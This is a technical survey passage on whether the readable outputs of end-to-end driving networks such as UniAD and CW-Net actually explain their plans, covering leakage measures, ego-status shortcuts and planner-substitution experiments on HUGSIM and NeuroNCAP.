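UniAD outputs the drivable area, but this output never reaches the planner. A single query represents the area, and only the map queries for lanes, boundaries and crossings continue to the motion module. Changing the whole decoded drivable area would therefore leave the plan unchanged. The planner may still use where the road is, because the BEV features can supply it, so an edit without effect shows only that this output is not an input to the plan, not that the road's shape was irrelevant.

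Other networks have more of their outputs on side branches. The network in *AutoE2E* plans directly from camera features and navigation context, and reconstructs the route as an auxiliary output. Look describes PARA-Drive as running its modules in parallel. If such a network can drive with its map head switched off, it doesn't need the displayed map to produce a plan.

Side branches can still influence a planner through training, because their losses shape the features that all branches share. This doesn't always help. Hu and colleagues trained a version of their network with a separate head for each task, and its plans had an average error of 1.15 m and a collision rate of 0.94%. Both figures were worse than those of the network trained only to plan, and much worse than those of the connected version. The multitask bird classifier, by contrast, was the most accurate of its group, so we can't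 tell from a network's performance whether its readable outputs are on a side branch.

### The car's own speed as a shortcut

Speed and recent movement, which researchers call ego status, need not come from the cameras. They are legitimate inputs because the right action depends on them. To stop within 20 m, a car travelling at 10 m/s has to brake at 2.5 m/s², but one travelling at 15 m/s has to brake at about 5.6 m/s². These figures come from the formula v²/(2d), which Aghajanzadeh and colleagues use to judge candidate speeds. Even the hand-written planners that Look ran on UniAD's decoded outputs receive the car's speed, acceleration and turning rate.

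A planner can score well using ego status alone, without any perception. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (Li et al., 2024) found that ego status dominated open-loop results on nuScenes and that a planner could match the state of the art using nothing else. In the comparison that Look reproduces, such a network received no images, so pedestrians could not have influenced its plans, yet it had a lower collision rate than UniAD (0.37% against 0.62%).

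Li and colleagues name the dataset's imbalance toward uneventful driving as one reason. In such driving, a car's current motion is a good guide to where it will be three seconds later, and a planner gains little from detecting a pedestrian who doesn't affect the route. They still regard driving as too safety-critical to depend on ego status alone.

These findings date from a time when researchers tested the best-known networks mainly on recordings. In *End-To-End Planning of Autonomous Driving in Industry and Academia*, Lan and Hao (2024) noted that nobody had yet demonstrated UniAD in closed loop. Later benchmarks make the shortcut easier to detect. NAVSIM, which evaluates plans in a simulation where other road users don't react, includes an ego-status network among its baselines, so readers can see how well a planner scores without cameras. Bench2Drive has 220 closed-loop routes through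 difficult situations. HUGSIM runs start at 1 m/s and end after about 100 seconds, so a car that kept its initial speed would cover only about 100 metres.

Closed-loop results have also changed views on which designs are better. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues observe that changes to network architecture often improved open-loop scores but brought much smaller gains on Bench2Drive than changes to the plan's representation and training objective. Replacing UniAD's planner with CLAP-AD raised its Bench2Drive driving score by 28.5 points, but this gain does not isolate the effect of the interface, because CLAP-AD also learns speed differently.

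A planner that ignores other road users will usually fail these tests, but a planner that passes may still use shortcuts in some situations. Look mentions two other shortcuts from earlier research: copying the driver's previous action and depending on the target point. A car could follow the target point through hundreds of junctions and respond to pedestrians at most of them, and its score would not show what it responded to at a particular junction.

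### Where driving networks differ from CBMs

Espinosa Zarlenga defines a CBM's concepts as a fixed list of yes-or-no labels. "Bone spur" has the same place in the list for every patient, and a value of zero means the patient has none. A driving network has to represent a number of objects that varies from scene to scene. During UniAD's training, an algorithm matches each newly visible object to whichever query fits it best, so the query that represents a lorry in one scene may represent a cyclist in another. When no pedestrian is present, the planner's side of the network receives no pedestrian query, rather than one with a score of zero. Correcting a missed detection would therefore require someone to supply a whole new vector.

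The concepts are also continuous, which makes leakage harder to define. In the earlier example, the true value of "pedestrian present" could not distinguish a person about to step into the road from one who would stay put. A true box might, since it gives the person's distance from the kerb and the direction they are facing. A planner that uses these differences is using the concept as labelled. But a continuous value can also carry hidden information. When Hu and colleagues evaluate forecasts, they accept a detected position up to one metre from the true one. A network could therefore shift a box by a few centimetres to encode a prediction of what the pedestrian will do, and its score would barely change.

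Box labels omit much that a good driver would want to know, including brake lights, indicators and where a pedestrian is looking. If a car's query contains the state of its brake lights, that counts as leakage under the definition used for CBMs, because the true box does not contain it. But UniAD's forecasting loss favors queries that contain such information, since a car with its brake lights on will probably slow down. The displayed forecast may then show a shorter path without showing that the brake lights are on. Whether this leakage makes the display misleading depends on how the planner uses the brake-light information beyond what the forecast already shows.

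The designers' claims also differ. Koh and colleagues presented CBMs as models whose answers depend only on the concepts. Hu and colleagues criticise networks that plan directly from images as hard to interpret, and they regard UniAD's intermediate results as interpretable, but they never claim that the plan depends only on those results. Leakage in UniAD therefore does not contradict its designers' claims, but it becomes a problem when a passenger or investigator treats the display as an explanation of the plan.

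CLAP-AD's speed selection comes closer to a real bottleneck. A simple rule chooses the speed from the collision, traffic-light and stop-sign scores, which Aghajanzadeh and colleagues propose using to trace driving failures to their source. They train each score on its own safety target instead of on the human driver's speed, so training puts less pressure on the scores to carry leaked information about what that driver did. However, CLAP-AD still learns the path by imitation from the ego queries. If the car had swerved instead of slowing near the pedestrian, the three scores would not explain the swerve.

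## How can leakage be measured?

Because accuracy can miss leakage, researchers have turned to information theory, which measures information in bits.

The entropy of a quantity Y, written H(Y), is the average uncertainty about its value. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and a certain outcome has none. In general,

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) · log₂ p(y),

where the sum runs over the possible values of Y. The mutual information between Y and another quantity C is then the difference between two entropies:

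I(Y; C) = H(Y) − H(Y | C).

Here H(Y | C) is the uncertainty about Y that remains for someone who knows C.

In the invented example of the pedestrian at the kerb, the right plan is to brake in a quarter of scenes and to drive on in the rest. The plan's entropy is 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × 0.415, or 0.811 bits. When no pedestrian is present, the plan is always to drive on, and when one is present, braking and driving on are equally likely, which leaves one bit of uncertainty. Each case makes up half of all scenes, so knowing the true concept leaves an average uncertainty of 0.5 bits. The true concept therefore carries 0.811 − 0.5, or 0.311 bits about the plan. The encoder's soft score determines the plan in every scene, so it carries all 0.811 bits. The task leakage is the difference between the two, 0.5 bits.

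### Scoring one concept at a time

Parisini and colleagues turn this subtraction into a concepts-task leakage score (CTL). For concept i, with true value c_i, learned representation ĉ_i and final answer y,

CTL_i = max(0, I(ĉ_i; y)/H(y) − I(c_i; y)/H(y)).

Dividing by H(y) expresses the leakage as a share of the total uncertainty about the answer. The pedestrian score has a CTL of 0.5/0.811, or about 0.62. A negative difference means the network learned the concept badly, and the formula sets the difference to zero. A model's overall CTL is the average over its concepts.

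Their inter-concept leakage score (ICL) compares pairs of concepts:

ICL_ij = max(0, I(ĉ_i; ĉ_j)/√(H(ĉ_i)·H(ĉ_j)) − I(c_i; c_j)/√(H(c_i)·H(c_j))).

The subtraction accounts for concepts that really occur together, such as matching head and tail colours in birds. The overall ICL is the average over all pairs of different concepts.

Because ICL compares two predictions, it can also rise when two detectors make related mistakes. If both give lower scores in dark images, their scores share information about the lighting, even if neither contains anything about the other concept. Espinosa Zarlenga avoids this by comparing a representation with the other concept's true value, but the printed inequality contains a slip. It reads I(Ĉ_i; C_i) > I(C_i; C_i), which can't hold, because a concept's information about itself is its entire entropy and no representation can contain more. The accompanying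 text describes two different concepts, so the condition should be

I(Ĉ_i; C_j) > I(C_i; C_j), with i ≠ j.

Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly for a trained network, since that would require the full probability distribution of its scores. Parisini and colleagues estimate them from the distances between data points, using the KSG estimator. For each example, it finds the distance to the third-nearest neighbour based on both variables together, then counts how many examples lie within that distance on each variable alone. If many do, the two variables are only weakly related.

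To validate the scores, Parisini and colleagues compared them with the accuracy a model loses to leakage when its predictor receives the true concepts. CTL and ICL correctly identified the leakier model in three pairs of models with nearly identical accuracy, including the Shapes3D pair described earlier. Both scores also stayed near zero, as they should, for the independently trained binary models.

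Across eight datasets, the correlation with lost accuracy ranged from 0.49 to 0.84 for CTL and from 0.41 to 0.86 for ICL. For an older score, based on training small networks to predict each concept from the others' representations, it ranged from −0.06 to 0.82. CTL's lowest correlation, on images of skin lesions, accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in lost accuracy. But the comparison is imperfect because, as Parisini and colleagues point out, a loss of accuracy under true concepts proves leakage, while the absence of a loss doesn't rule it out.

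The error in a mutual information estimate also depends on how many numbers a representation contains, so subtracting an estimate for a single true value from one for a long vector can give a misleading result. For concept embedding models, which use 16 numbers per concept, Parisini and colleagues therefore dropped the subtraction and reported only the total information about the answer, which includes information the concept is supposed to carry. Comparing a driving network's query of 256 numbers with a box of seven numbers would raise the same difficulty.

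### Scoring all concepts together

Makonnen and colleagues take a different approach in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*. They ask how much the learned concepts add about the answer for someone who already knows all the true ones:

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c).

They estimate the two terms by training two classifiers to predict the answer, one from the true concepts alone and one from the true and learned concepts together. A classifier's log loss on an example is −log₂ p, where p is the probability it assigned to the correct answer. The average log loss over new examples, which is the cross-entropy in bits, approximates the remaining uncertainty about the answer.

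In the pedestrian example, the best classifier given only the true concept assigns braking a probability of 50% whenever a pedestrian is present. Its log loss is one bit in those scenes, which make up half of the total, so it averages 0.5 bits overall. A classifier that also receives the soft score can assign a probability of 100% to the correct action in every scene, which gives a loss of zero. The estimated leakage is the difference between the two average losses, again 0.5 bits.

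The method needs well-calibrated probabilities. A classifier that gives the correct answer a probability of only 0.1% incurs a loss of about ten bits on that example, which can outweigh many good predictions. Makonnen and colleagues therefore adjust each classifier's confidence on separate data before using its losses.

A test of the measure used artificial data with 500 or 2,500 input features. The first b features determined the true concepts, while the remaining features leaked into the concept scores and also influenced the answer. As b increases, fewer features are left to leak, so the estimate should fall. It did in nearly all settings, over 30 values of b. XGBoost, a method that adds up many small decision trees, gave the steadiest results. Random forests often produced negative estimates, although the true quantity cannot be negative. This can happen when extra inputs make a classifier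 worse on new examples.

This test shows that the estimate moves in the right direction, but not that its size is correct. An estimator that always returned half of the true leakage would also have passed. In most of the experiments, the researchers constructed the "learned" concepts themselves. A preliminary test did use trained CBMs, and the estimate fell as the weight λ on concept accuracy rose, but the data were still artificial.

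The two approaches can disagree about the same model. Suppose a bird classifier's "tail colour" score also reveals head colour, which helps to identify the species. CTL counts this as task leakage because it compares the tail score only with the true tail colour. Makonnen and colleagues' joint measure doesn't, because the true head colour is already among the known concepts. The reverse can happen when information is spread across scores. Suppose one score contains a random yes-or-no value and another records whether that value matches the answer. Neither score is informative alone, but together they determine the answer, so the joint measure would be nonzero even though CTL would be zero.

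The joint measure, I(y; ĉ | c), also has an upper limit, because the encoder can't supply more information than the image contains. The limit is I(y; x | c), the information about y that the image contains but the concept list misses. In the pedestrian example, the limit is 0.5 bits, and the soft score reaches it. If the list were complete, the measure would be zero even for a predictor that relied entirely on hidden details of the scores. Makonnen and colleagues suggest dividing the measure by its limit to get the share of the missing information that the model leaks.

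*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) uses a simpler measure that isn't expressed in bits. It orders the concepts from least to most correlated with the answer and restricts the concept layer to progressively longer lists. At each length, it compares how well the learned and the true concepts predict the answer, then averages the gaps in favour of the learned ones. A concept that should be irrelevant but predicts the answer well therefore stands out early.

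None of these measures counts extra information that isn't about the answer or another named concept. Almudévar and colleagues found an example in a CBM's representation, which contained information about the scene's orientation.

### Why a low score can be misleading

In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) calculated CTL and ICL for four kinds of concept model on an artificial task. The models sorted pictures of fictional robots into two types, and the researchers knew exactly which body parts determined the type. The concept list was deliberately incomplete. It named the six foot shapes in the training pictures, but the test pictures contained ten.

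They tested a standard CBM, a concept embedding model, a probabilistic CBM and an energy-based CBM. The probabilistic CBM represents each concept as a range of possible vectors, and the energy-based CBM trains concept detection and label prediction jointly on one encoding of the image. They also replaced each model's concept outputs with its own predictions rounded to yes or no. This doesn't change which concepts the model predicts, so any loss of accuracy must come from losing other information in the outputs.

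| Model | CTL | ICL | Change in accuracy with its own rounded concepts (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CBM | 0.052 | 0.012 | 0.0 |
| Concept embedding model | 0.098 | 0.024 | −18.0 |
| Probabilistic CBM | 0.108 | 0.041 | −17.7 |
| Energy-based CBM | 0.002 | 0.000 | −6.0 |

The leakage scores come from a single training run, so the small gap between the embedding and probabilistic models may be chance. The energy-based model scores near zero because, until someone intervenes on a concept, it predicts the robot's type from its encoding of the image and not from its concepts. This bypass already supplies what the predictor needs, so the concept scores are unlikely to contain leaked information. Judged by CTL and ICL alone, it would be the cleanest of the four models, even though its concepts explain the least about how it reached an answer.

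A model with a low leakage score therefore still needs a separate check for bypasses. The rounding test is one such check, and the energy-based model lost six points of accuracy when it had to use its own concept values. The results for the embedding and probabilistic models show that this test alone can't distinguish a bypass from leakage, but a loss of accuracy combined with a near-zero leakage score suggests a bypass.

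By contrast, the standard CBM's scores contained extra information about the robot's type, but rounding them did not hurt performance, presumably because its predictor had learned from true yes-or-no values and did not use the extra detail.

Skirzyński and colleagues found a more subtle case in the embedding model. They tested whether probes could use its concept vectors to tell pointed feet from flat ones on robots whose foot shapes were missing from the training pictures. Probes trained on such robots were right at least 99% of the time, but probes trained on the training robots were right only 30% to 90% of the time, depending on the run. The vectors contained information about foot shape, but in a form that a predictor trained on familiar robots could hardly use. An estimator that fits a new classifier to the vectors could count all of this information as leakage.

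### A proposed measure for driving networks

Parisini and colleagues tested their leakage scores on artificial data, birds and skin lesions. A brief search found no driving network that anyone has scored for leakage. The measure proposed below adapts Makonnen and colleagues' method.

Let Z stand for a network's latent queries, D for its decoded outputs, and Y for the plan, which the researcher sorts into a few categories such as "brake", "keep speed" and "swerve left". The surplus information about the plan is

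I(Y; Z) − I(Y; D) = H(Y | D) − H(Y | Z).

The output heads compute D from Z, so the true surplus is never negative and equals I(Y; Z | D). This is Makonnen and colleagues' formula with decoded outputs in place of true concepts. If the display in the pedestrian example shows only whether a pedestrian is present, the surplus is 0.5 bits.

A researcher could estimate leakage by training one predictor to forecast the plan's category from the decoded outputs and another to forecast it from the queries. The estimate is the first predictor's average log loss minus the second's. For instance, losses of 0.9 and 0.6 bits would give an estimate of 0.3 bits. Both predictors should be tested on whole drives not used in training, because neighbouring frames of one drive are almost identical.

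This method avoids comparing KSG estimates for representations of different widths, but it depends on the quality of the two predictors. The estimated surplus will be too large if the predictor for the decoded outputs is weak, and too small if the predictor for the queries is weak. When D is a function of Z, giving the second predictor both Z and D leaves the true value unchanged and makes a negative estimate less likely. Using both also suits UniAD, whose planner receives the ego query but not the object queries from which the boxes come. If Z is only the ego query, D is not a function of Z, and the quantity to estimate is H(Y | D) − H(Y | D, Z).

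The result also depends on what counts as a decoded output. If the display printed the pedestrian's score to two decimal places, a careful viewer could tell 0.95 from 0.75, and the surplus in the example would disappear. D should therefore contain what the passenger or investigator can read, at the precision they can read it.

The decoded outputs D, rather than the true annotations, are the right reference for testing whether the display accounts for the plan. Suppose the network detects a pedestrian who isn't there, shows a box around her and brakes. A passenger can see the false detection on the display, so it doesn't add to the surplus beyond D. But the annotations contain no pedestrian, so a measure based on them would count the same information as leakage. The annotations are the right reference for testing whether the queries match their labels.

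There is a similar choice for Y. If Y is the human driver's recorded path, the surplus measures how much useful driving information the queries contain beyond the display. The planner plays no part in that calculation, so the surplus could be large even if the planner ignored the queries. For an investigator, Y should be the network's own plan, written Ŷ. A planner that always gives the same plan for the same inputs then allows a complete breakdown:

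H(Ŷ) = I(Ŷ; D) + I(Ŷ; Z | D) + H(Ŷ | Z).

Suppose the planner in the pedestrian example also has to turn or go straight, each half of the time, and follows a route command that is unrelated to the pedestrian and absent from the queries. The plan's entropy rises by one bit to 1.811 bits:

| Part of the plan's uncertainty | Formula | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable from the display | I(Ŷ; D) | 0.311 |
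| Predictable only with the queries | I(Ŷ; Z \| D) | 0.5 |
| Not predictable from the queries | H(Ŷ \| Z) | 1.0 |

The last row checks for bypasses, because any part of the planner's output that the queries don't determine must depend on information that reached the planner by another path. In this example, that information is the route command, which an investigator can look up. Both predictors should therefore receive the command and the car's speed as additional inputs. The last row would then fall to zero here. In a real network, anything left would come from the predictor's own errors or from less readable sources such as BEV features.

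An average over all driving would still obscure a large surplus in the few scenes that matter most. If the queries add 0.5 bits in the 5% of scenes where another road user affects the plan, and nothing elsewhere, the average surplus is only 0.025 bits. Researchers would need to report those scenes separately. They would also need to use the same plan categories for every network, since finer categories usually raise the number of bits.

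A zero in the last row would not prove that the planner uses the queries. If both the BEV features and the pedestrian's query contain her position, the query can predict the plan perfectly even when the planner takes her position only from the BEV features. Predictions from recorded data can't show which source the planner uses, so a researcher would have to change one and leave the other as it was.

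## How well does a planner drive on decoded outputs or named concepts alone?

One way to change what a planner receives is to replace the learned planner with one that can use only the decoded outputs. If the replacement drives well, those outputs contain enough information for the situations tested. Look replaced UniAD's learned planner with hand-written planners of the kind found in robotics textbooks.

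### Sixteen textbook planners on UniAD's outputs

Look kept UniAD's published weights frozen and ran the whole network on every frame, but replaced its final plan with one from a textbook planner. Each planner tested received UniAD's tracked road users with their six-second forecasts, the predicted vehicle occupancy, masks of the drivable area, the route command, and the car's own speed, acceleration and turning rate. It had no map or latent vectors, and it returned six waypoints to the controller that normally follows UniAD's plan.

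Every planner combines a path source, which gives the path to follow, with a trajectory method, which sets the car's speed and how far it deviates from that path. The simplest path source generates several curves that turn as the route command requires and uses the one that stays on the predicted road longest as a reference line. The others search for a way around obstacles. A\* searches a grid of half-metre cells, hybrid A\* uses only arcs that a car can steer, and RRT\* grows a tree of random samples.

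Among the trajectory methods, the lattice planner samples many curves and returns the best-scoring one without a collision. The optimization planner adjusts the controls of a simple car model over the next three seconds. The s–t search keeps the path fixed and looks for a speed profile that avoids the forecast positions of other road users. The dynamic window approach compares the arcs that the car can reach within half a second and discards any that would leave it unable to stop in time.

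Look ran all sixteen combinations on the 436 scenarios of HUGSIM, a simulator that renders camera images from real drives. The HUGSIM score multiplies route completion by an average of marks for avoiding collisions, staying on the road, time to collision and comfort. UniAD's own planner scored 32.0 out of 100.

| Path source | Lattice | Optimization | s–t search | Dynamic window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
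| Reference line | 34.9 | 35.6 | 29.5 | 31.5 |
| A\* | 35.9 | 33.8 | 26.2 | 35.7 |
| Hybrid A\* | 35.1 | 41.8 | 30.7 | 33.9 |
| RRT\* | 30.7 | 41.0 | 31.2 | 28.0 |

Nine of the sixteen scored higher than UniAD's planner and seven lower. The two highest scores are 9.7 and 9.0 points above UniAD's, with a standard error of 1.4 in each case. Gaps that large are unlikely to come only from picking the best of sixteen after the fact. Look also used the settings chosen for nuScenes, without tuning on HUGSIM.

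Using decoded outputs from the same network, one planner in the table scored 41.8 and another scored 26.2, so a poor score from one planner would not have shown that the outputs lacked information. All sixteen planners collided less often per step than UniAD's, but only the best two also completed more of the route. The others drove more slowly and covered less distance. The s–t search, for example, barely accelerated from its starting speed.

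### Where the best textbook planner gains and fails

The gain of the best combination, hybrid A\* with optimization, depends strongly on what the inserted car does.

| Inserted car | Gain in points (standard error) | Score of hybrid A\* with optimization | Score of UniAD's planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | 18.8 (4.2) | 45.4 | 26.6 |
| Oncoming | 17.8 (4.1) | 30.3 | 12.5 |
| Crossing | 15.1 (8.0) | 37.1 | 22.0 |
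| Same direction | 10.8 (3.4) | 54.9 | 44.0 |
| Several types | 9.8 (5.4) | 30.9 | 21.1 |
| None | 8.1 (3.0) | 67.4 | 59.3 |
| Steers at the ego vehicle | −1.0 (2.8) | 12.9 | 13.9 |

In one scenario, a car stands 20 m ahead. UniAD's planner keeps going, hits it after four seconds and scores 1, while the textbook planner passes it on the left and scores 99. Most standing cars block cells on the grid that hybrid A\* searches, so the path leads around them. A car that UniAD detects in the middle of the lane and aligned with it doesn't block cells, because it may only be waiting in traffic. Across the 80 scenarios with a standing car, UniAD's planner hit it in 39% and the textbook planner in 16%.

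UniAD's planner hit a car in 182 runs. In 31 of them, the textbook planner completed the route, and Look attributes these crashes to UniAD's planner rather than its perception. In another 131, the textbook planner also hit a car. Look could not determine which part of the network was at fault in those runs, because it never ran the textbook planners on the simulator's true object positions. In the remaining 20, the textbook planner neither hit a car nor completed the route.

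Look describes the two planners as having the same perception. They share a perception network, but it does not always give them the same boxes, because the cars' cameras record different images once the cars take different paths in a closed-loop test. A planner could therefore avoid a crash because it reached the spot later, rather than because it used a detection better. The textbook planner started more slowly, reaching 2.2 m/s after one second, compared with 3.5 m/s for UniAD's planner.

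However, caution doesn't explain the average gain. The textbook planner gained only 4.0 points in the 133 scenarios where it was much slower over the first four seconds, but 14.6 points in the 110 where the two speeds were nearly equal. Lucky timing is therefore unlikely to explain most of the improvement, though it could still explain any one of the 31 escapes.

The textbook planner brought no gain against cars that steer at the ego vehicle. UniAD's forecasts miss the other car's turn, so the textbook planner checks its path against the wrong predicted motion. The outcome then depends on timing, and in the largest losses UniAD's own planner, which drives faster, had already passed when the other car arrived. The textbook planner also left the route more often in turns, because UniAD's road masks often missed the branch it needed to take. In both cases, the planner received only the decoded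 outputs and had no other information to correct them with.

### A braking rule that uses UniAD's detections

An earlier experiment, *NeuroNCAP* (Ljungbergh, Tonderski and colleagues, 2024), used a much simpler rule. It rebuilt 14 recorded nuScenes drives in a simulator and placed another vehicle on a collision course, with the crash due in about four seconds unless the car braked or steered. The other vehicle was stationary in the lane, approaching head-on, or crossing from the side. Each scenario ran 100 times with small variations.

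Their rule keeps the car at its current velocity unless UniAD detects an object in a corridor ahead, in which case the car brakes. The corridor extends two metres to each side and as far ahead as the car will travel in two seconds.

A run without a collision scores 5. Otherwise the score is

4 · max(0, 1 − v_i/v_r),

where v_i is the speed of the impact and v_r is the speed it would have had if the car had done nothing. Halving the impact speed therefore earns 2 points. The table also includes the networks without their final step, the one that moves waypoints away from predicted occupancy. VAD normally has no such step, so Ljungbergh and colleagues built one from its forecasts.

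| Planner | Average score | Collisions, standing | Collisions, head-on | Collisions, side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braking rule on UniAD's detections | 2.65 | 9.6% | 100% | 100% |
| UniAD without its final step | 0.73 | 87.8% | 98.4% | 79.6% |
| UniAD, complete | 1.84 | 34.8% | 92.4% | 78.8% |
| VAD as published | 0.66 | 96.2% | 99.6% | 81.6% |
| VAD with an added final step | 2.75 | 28.7% | 73.6% | 49.8% |

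A one-sentence rule beat the complete UniAD on average score, although its average collision rate was slightly higher (69.9% against 68.7%). The rule did well with stationary vehicles and reduced the speed of head-on impacts, which braking alone cannot prevent. It was worse than UniAD at avoiding vehicles coming from the side, presumably because they enter the corridor too late.

UniAD detected 97% of the standing vehicles at 5 to 15 m and 98% at 15 to 25 m, so poor detection does not explain why it crashed into them. Ljungbergh and colleagues counted a detection as correct if it overlapped the vehicle or its centre was within two metres, which is lenient but accurate enough for a planner that needs to brake. They conclude that the planner could not handle situations so unlike its training data.

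Although VAD's training penalizes plans that conflict with its own forecasts and map lines, the trained network drove into nearly every stationary vehicle. When the researchers used the same forecasts to correct the finished plan, the average collision rate fell from 92.5% to 50.7%. The forecasts therefore contained information that could improve the plan, but the training penalty had not made the planner use it in these scenarios.

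Correcting a plan with decoded occupancy can also cause a collision. The final step moves each waypoint separately, and in some runs it pushed successive waypoints in opposite directions around the obstacle. The car then steered into the other vehicle and accelerated just before the impact.

### What these substitutions show about the learned planner

In the runs where a textbook planner avoided the crash, UniAD's decoded outputs, together with the route command and the car's own motion, contained enough information to complete the route. UniAD's learned planner had access to the BEV features from which those outputs derive. Look compared the textbook planners with UniAD's complete plan, which includes a final step that also receives the decoded occupancy. The most natural explanation for many of these crashes is that the learned planner made poor use of the information it had.

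It is still unclear what the learned planner did use, because several errors would lead to the same crash. The planner may have ignored the standing car 20 m ahead, or treated it as if it were about to move off. It may have continued the vehicle's current motion, or the final step may have moved the waypoints too little.

The same limit applies when a plan is good. If a textbook planner slows down when given the box of the pedestrian at the kerb, the box was enough to make it slow down, but UniAD's own planner might still have slowed for the red light. In terms of the proposed leakage measure, Look tested whether the decoded outputs D support a good plan, but did not measure how much of UniAD's own plan Ŷ those outputs can predict.

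The comparison also changed both the inputs and the type of planner. The textbook planners explicitly penalize coming close to other road users, while UniAD's planner learned from human driving, which includes few near-crashes. A learned planner that received only boxes and forecasts might crash just as often as UniAD's, so these results are not evidence that boxes are better inputs than queries.

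They also do not show that decoded outputs suffice for driving in general. HUGSIM inserts only cars, and NeuroNCAP's renderer cannot produce realistic pedestrians. HUGSIM's score ignores whether a planner stops at red lights, so a textbook planner loses no points for UniAD's lack of a traffic-light output. The score also does not penalize driving in the oncoming lane. Even under these conditions, the best textbook planner scored 41.8 out of 100, and only 13.0 in the hardest group of scenarios. WA-JEPA, a learned model, scored 44.9 on the same set. On NeuroNCAP's head-on scenarios, *VaViM and VaVAM* (2025) reports a score of 2.38 for a planner built on a video-generating network, compared with 1.80 for the braking rule.

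Better inputs might help the textbook planners a lot. On nuPlan, where they received true object positions and a map, the best of them scored 90.0, within three points of PDM-Closed, a leading rule-based planner. Hybrid A\* with optimization scored 81.6. The nuPlan and HUGSIM scores are not comparable, but the nuPlan results suggest that the planning rules work well when the scene description is accurate.

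A less drastic approach keeps the learned planner and adds explicit rules after it. In *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) left VAD frozen and adjusted its plans by weighing progress against conflicts with predicted road users. On the 220 routes of Bench2Drive, the driving score rose from 42.26 to 55.89 and collisions fell from 117 to 97. Their system also uses range measurements to limit the car's speed and can fall back on the centre line of the route, so the predictions may not account for the whole gain.

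### From boxes to named concepts

Driving networks already produce boxes and forecasts. A designer can instead choose concepts that people can read and base the driving decision on those. *Driving through the Concept Gridlock* (Echterhoff, Yan and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt that used 643 short scene descriptions, such as "a pedestrian crossing". Some came from nuScenes, and the language model GPT-3.5 wrote the rest. CLIP, a network that places images and text in a common space, scored how well each description matched each video frame. A second network then predicted the steering angle and the distance to the vehicle in front from these scores.

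With concepts as input, the second network's average distance error on highway recordings was 0.97 m, compared with 3.79 m with ordinary image features. Its steering error was much worse with concepts, at 0.7 compared with 0.03. The network also received past speeds, steering angles and distances, which bypass the concepts and are especially useful for predicting the next distance. Crowdworkers judged all three top concepts for a video correct in only about a fifth of their reviews. The study therefore shows that a network can predict control commands with a concept layer in place, but not that the concepts account for those predictions. It did not test closed-loop driving.

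*Driving the Wrong Way* (2026) looks for concepts inside a finished planner. It separates the planner's internal activity into a small number of active, readable concepts and relates them to the scores of candidate paths. Nobody has to choose the concepts in advance, but the planner still bases its decisions on its original vectors.

### A concept layer in a Motional planner

CW-Net (concept-wrapper network) goes further and passes the decision through the named concepts. Researchers at MIT and Motional, a self-driving car company, installed it in a working vehicle. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2024) describes the method, which later appeared in *Nature*.

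Unlike UniAD's planner, Motional's receives a symbolic description of the scene, with road users, a map and a route, from a separate perception module. However, how it chooses a path is hard to interpret. One network proposes k candidate trajectories, τ_1 to τ_k. An encoder E combines each candidate with a summary h of the scene into a vector z_i = E(h, τ_i). A reward layer R maps z_i to a reward that estimates how human-like the candidate is, and the car follows the candidate with the highest reward. The planner learned these rewards from 80 hours of expert driving.

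Kenny and colleagues removed R and put two new layers in its place. A concept classifier C computes a list of concept values for each candidate, and a new reward layer R′ computes the reward from that list:

c_i = C(z_i), r′_i = R′(c_i).

The concepts are types of driving scenario, such as "approaching stopped vehicle" or "close to cyclist". The researchers froze everything before the classifier and trained the two new layers together. They used scenario labels to supervise the concept values and the original planner's choices to supervise the rewards. In CBM terms, this is joint training on a frozen encoder, where the task is to imitate the original planner.

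In closed-loop nuPlan simulations, every driving metric stayed within 1% of the original planner's value. The concept classifier was much less successful, with a mean accuracy of 54% on new data. It found 77% of the cases in which a concept applied (recall), but only 23% of its positive answers were correct (precision). The F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.31.

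### Three tests with a safety driver

Kenny and colleagues then tested the car on a closed course and a private lot. A screen showed the detected objects, the planned path and the concept values as percentages.

In one test, the car kept stopping shortly before a pick-up and drop-off zone. The safety driver thought the zone was the cause, but the screen showed a high value for "close to another vehicle". When the driver moved the car away from some parked vehicles, the value dropped and the car set off. This supports the explanation that the car was stopping because of the parked vehicles, although moving it may have changed more than its distance from them. The test used a variant of CW-Net's architecture, so the result may not apply to the main version.

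At another location, the car repeatedly stopped beside a traffic cone. The value for "approaching stopped vehicle" peaked just before each stop, though no vehicle was there. When the researchers removed the cone, the car still stopped at the same place, with nearly the same pattern of speed and concept values. Kenny and colleagues conclude that the planner had wrongly detected a stopped vehicle.

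The unit named "approaching stopped vehicle" may instead have come to respond to other reasons for stopping, because the concept classifier was trained together with the reward layer. It would then peak before the stop whether or not anything in the scene resembled a stopped vehicle. Removing the cone cannot show whether the unit falsely detected a stopped vehicle or responded to another reason for stopping.

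The cyclist test is the most relevant to the pedestrian at the kerb. The car stopped safely every time it approached a cyclist, but the value for "close to cyclist" stayed below 1%. Once the driver noticed the low value, they began to engage self-driving mode at lower speeds. A later analysis found that the perception system had detected the cyclist, but the planner lacked suitable input features for cyclists and had chosen paths that would have hit this one. Separate built-in rules overrode the planner and stopped the car.

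The low value on the concept display gave the driver a reason to doubt that the planner had responded to the cyclist. Without that value, anyone who saw the correct detection and the safe stop would naturally have assumed that the planner had responded. But the classifier makes so many mistakes that the low value could also have been a misclassification. Only the analysis of the planner's inputs and chosen paths established what had happened.

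Kenny and colleagues also recreated the three situations in an online study with 120 people. One group received CW-Net's explanations, and a control group received generic ones. Participants rated how strongly they agreed with the driver's mistaken first impression. The average rating was 3.37 with CW-Net's explanations and 5.46 with generic ones, a large difference (Cohen's d = 1.58, or about one and a half standard deviations).

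These ratings show that the explanations changed people's minds, but a convincing false explanation might have done the same. Asking people to predict the car's behaviour is a better test, because their predictions can be compared with what the car does. MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* describes larger online studies, based on real situations from Las Vegas, in which the explanations improved people's predictions. People can still predict correctly when a concept's name is wrong, since a misnamed unit that responds to any reason for stopping would be an excellent guide to when the car will stop.

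### Are the explanations causally faithful?

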